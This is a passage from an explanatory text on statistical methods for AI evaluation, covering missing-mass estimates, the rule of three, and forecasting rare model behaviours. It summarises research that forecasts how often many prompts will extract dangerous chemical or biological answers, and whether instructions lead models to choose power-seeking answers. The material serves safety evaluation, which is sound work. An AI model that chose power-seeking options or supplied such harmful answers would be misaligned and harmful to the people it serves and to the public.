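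The questions have to be new, because repeated attempts at the same question aren't independent. A model that always picks option C on a question will get it right five times out of five if C happens to be correct. With five options per question, that could produce about 200 false discoveries in 1,000 tasks.

New questions also protect against memorised answers. For the 2024 version of his study, Kosinski used forty new false-belief tasks, written by an assistant who didn't know what he hoped to find. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had matched older children on the original tasks, which suggests that those tasks overstated its ability.

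GPT-4 did better in other tests. The same review describes a 2024 study that collected many earlier theory-of-mind tasks, in which GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them at understanding irony. The survey that gives the 93% figure cites evidence that GPT-4 and two other models beat children aged seven to ten on simple false beliefs, but did less well when they had to work out what one person thinks another believes. The survey cautions that such structured tasks may overstate how robust the models' social reasoning is. The claim about GPT-3.5 failed the third check, while the evidence for GPT-4 is considerably stronger but not settled.

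### Did the model do the work, and is the ability new?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described in a blog post how to reach about 50% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark with GPT-4o. The software around the model gave it each puzzle as an image and as several kinds of text, including lists of differences between grids and lists of connected shapes. Finding those shapes is part of the puzzle, and the software did it for the model. The software also supplied handwritten examples and had the model write a program for each solution.

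An evaluator can separate the model's contribution from the software's by running the model without the software, then running the software with a much weaker model. If the weaker model does nearly as well, most of the ability comes from the software. If neither does well without the other, the ability comes from the combination, and a report should describe it that way, as ARC Prize now does by publishing scores from two harnesses.

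Running older models with the same elicitation shows whether the ability is new. The MIT study gave only GPT-4 the worked examples, self-criticism and simulated experts. The other models answered the plain questions and scored between 35% and 48%, so comparing those scores with GPT-4's 100% compares set-ups as well as models. Even with correct grading, the study could not have shown how much the extra help would have raised a weaker model's score.

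### Missing mass

Once the false discoveries are gone, an evaluator may want to know how much the search has missed. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next task drawn from a source belongs to a kind that has not yet appeared. The *Good–Turing estimate* of it, which grew out of Alan Turing's codebreaking during the Second World War and which his colleague I. J. Good later published, is

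missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of draws)

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 conversations at random from a model's records and sorts them by the main ability each one required. If 60 abilities appear only once, the missing mass is about 60/1,000, or 6%.

To see why this works, suppose we remove each conversation from the sample in turn and check whether its ability appears in the other 999. For 60 of the conversations it doesn't, so those 60 would have shown a new ability to someone who had seen all the rest. The next conversation is in almost the same position as a removed one, so we can estimate its chance of showing a new ability as 60 in 1,000. More generally, an ability that turns up with probability p on each draw appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), the chance that the ability is absent from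 the first n − 1 draws and appears in the next one. Summing over all abilities gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws.

The estimate has a standard error of roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of abilities seen once and twice. If 30 abilities appeared twice, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so the missing mass is probably between 4% and 8%.

A missing mass of 6% could consist of 60 abilities that each turn up once in 1,000 conversations, or of 60,000 that each turn up once in a million. The estimate is the same in both cases, and it doesn't measure how important the missing abilities are. It also depends on how finely the evaluator divides abilities. If translating songs, poems and recipes counts as three abilities instead of one, more abilities will appear only once and the estimate will rise.

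The draws must also be random. About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end of Lu and colleagues' search, but that figure doesn't estimate the missing mass, because the proposals were meant to differ from earlier ones the model had seen.

### An ability that never appeared

For a single ability, we can use a simpler calculation called the *rule of three*. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/n. With a success rate of p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 attempts with no successes, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%.

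A success rate just under 0.3% may not be very reassuring for a popular model, because a million similar attempts by users would produce nearly 3,000 successes. An evaluator would need about three million attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the average rate is below one in a million.

The limit also applies to only one ability at a time. A hundred abilities could each have a success rate of 0.1%, and 1,000 failures on any one of them would not contradict that rate. A user who tried each ability once would then have nearly a 10% chance of at least one success.

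### Forecasting rare behaviours

The rule of three treats all failures alike, although some come much closer to success than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that extra information to predict what will happen when a model gets far more prompts than anyone can test. For each test prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. A prompt that nearly always gets a refusal may still have a probability of one in 10,000. Their forecast takes four steps:

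1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of prompts scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The line means that each time the number of prompts goes up tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the best one reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

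| Prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 1,000 test prompts and up to 90,000 further prompts to predict. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating a model's probabilities for a given text takes little computation. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very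 far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

A more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast whether standing instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The mean error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points on questions where none of the instructions tested had made the power-seeking answer more than 50% likely.

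Even if no single prompt works well, many weak ones can add up. The chance of at least one success in n prompts, each tried once, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 prompts that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this comes to 63%.

An evaluator could forecast a rare ability the same way, for example by measuring how often a model solves each of 1,000 hard programming problems and predicting the highest success rate among 100,000 such problems. But she would have to name the ability and have a way to recognise success. The forecasts also rest on ten prompts, so a different test set can produce a different forecast. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to a thousandfold increase in prompts, while a popular model receives billions of requests a day.

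### Tasks that the source never supplies

All three estimates assume that future tasks will come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and point out that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their prompts to it, and that users may find new uses for it.

If no conversation in the developer's records contains a genome, the hypothetical model that can spot biological threats in genomes will produce the same records as an otherwise identical model that can't. The number of abilities seen once, the counts of failures and the elicitation probabilities will then be the same for both models, and so will any estimate calculated from those records, however many conversations it uses. A missing mass of 0.1% means that about one in 1,000 further conversations of the same sort will need an ability not yet seen, but it puts no limit on what the model will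 do when a laboratory starts sending it genomes.

Evaluators can at least test whether an estimate holds for tasks from other sources. They could sort 1,000 conversations from ordinary users, calculate the missing mass, and then collect a few hundred tasks from, say, the daily work of a hospital or a shipyard. If the estimate was 6% and 40% of the new tasks need abilities that never appeared in the conversations, the first source was a poor guide to the second. Repeating this with several very different sources would give a rough idea of how much each new source adds.
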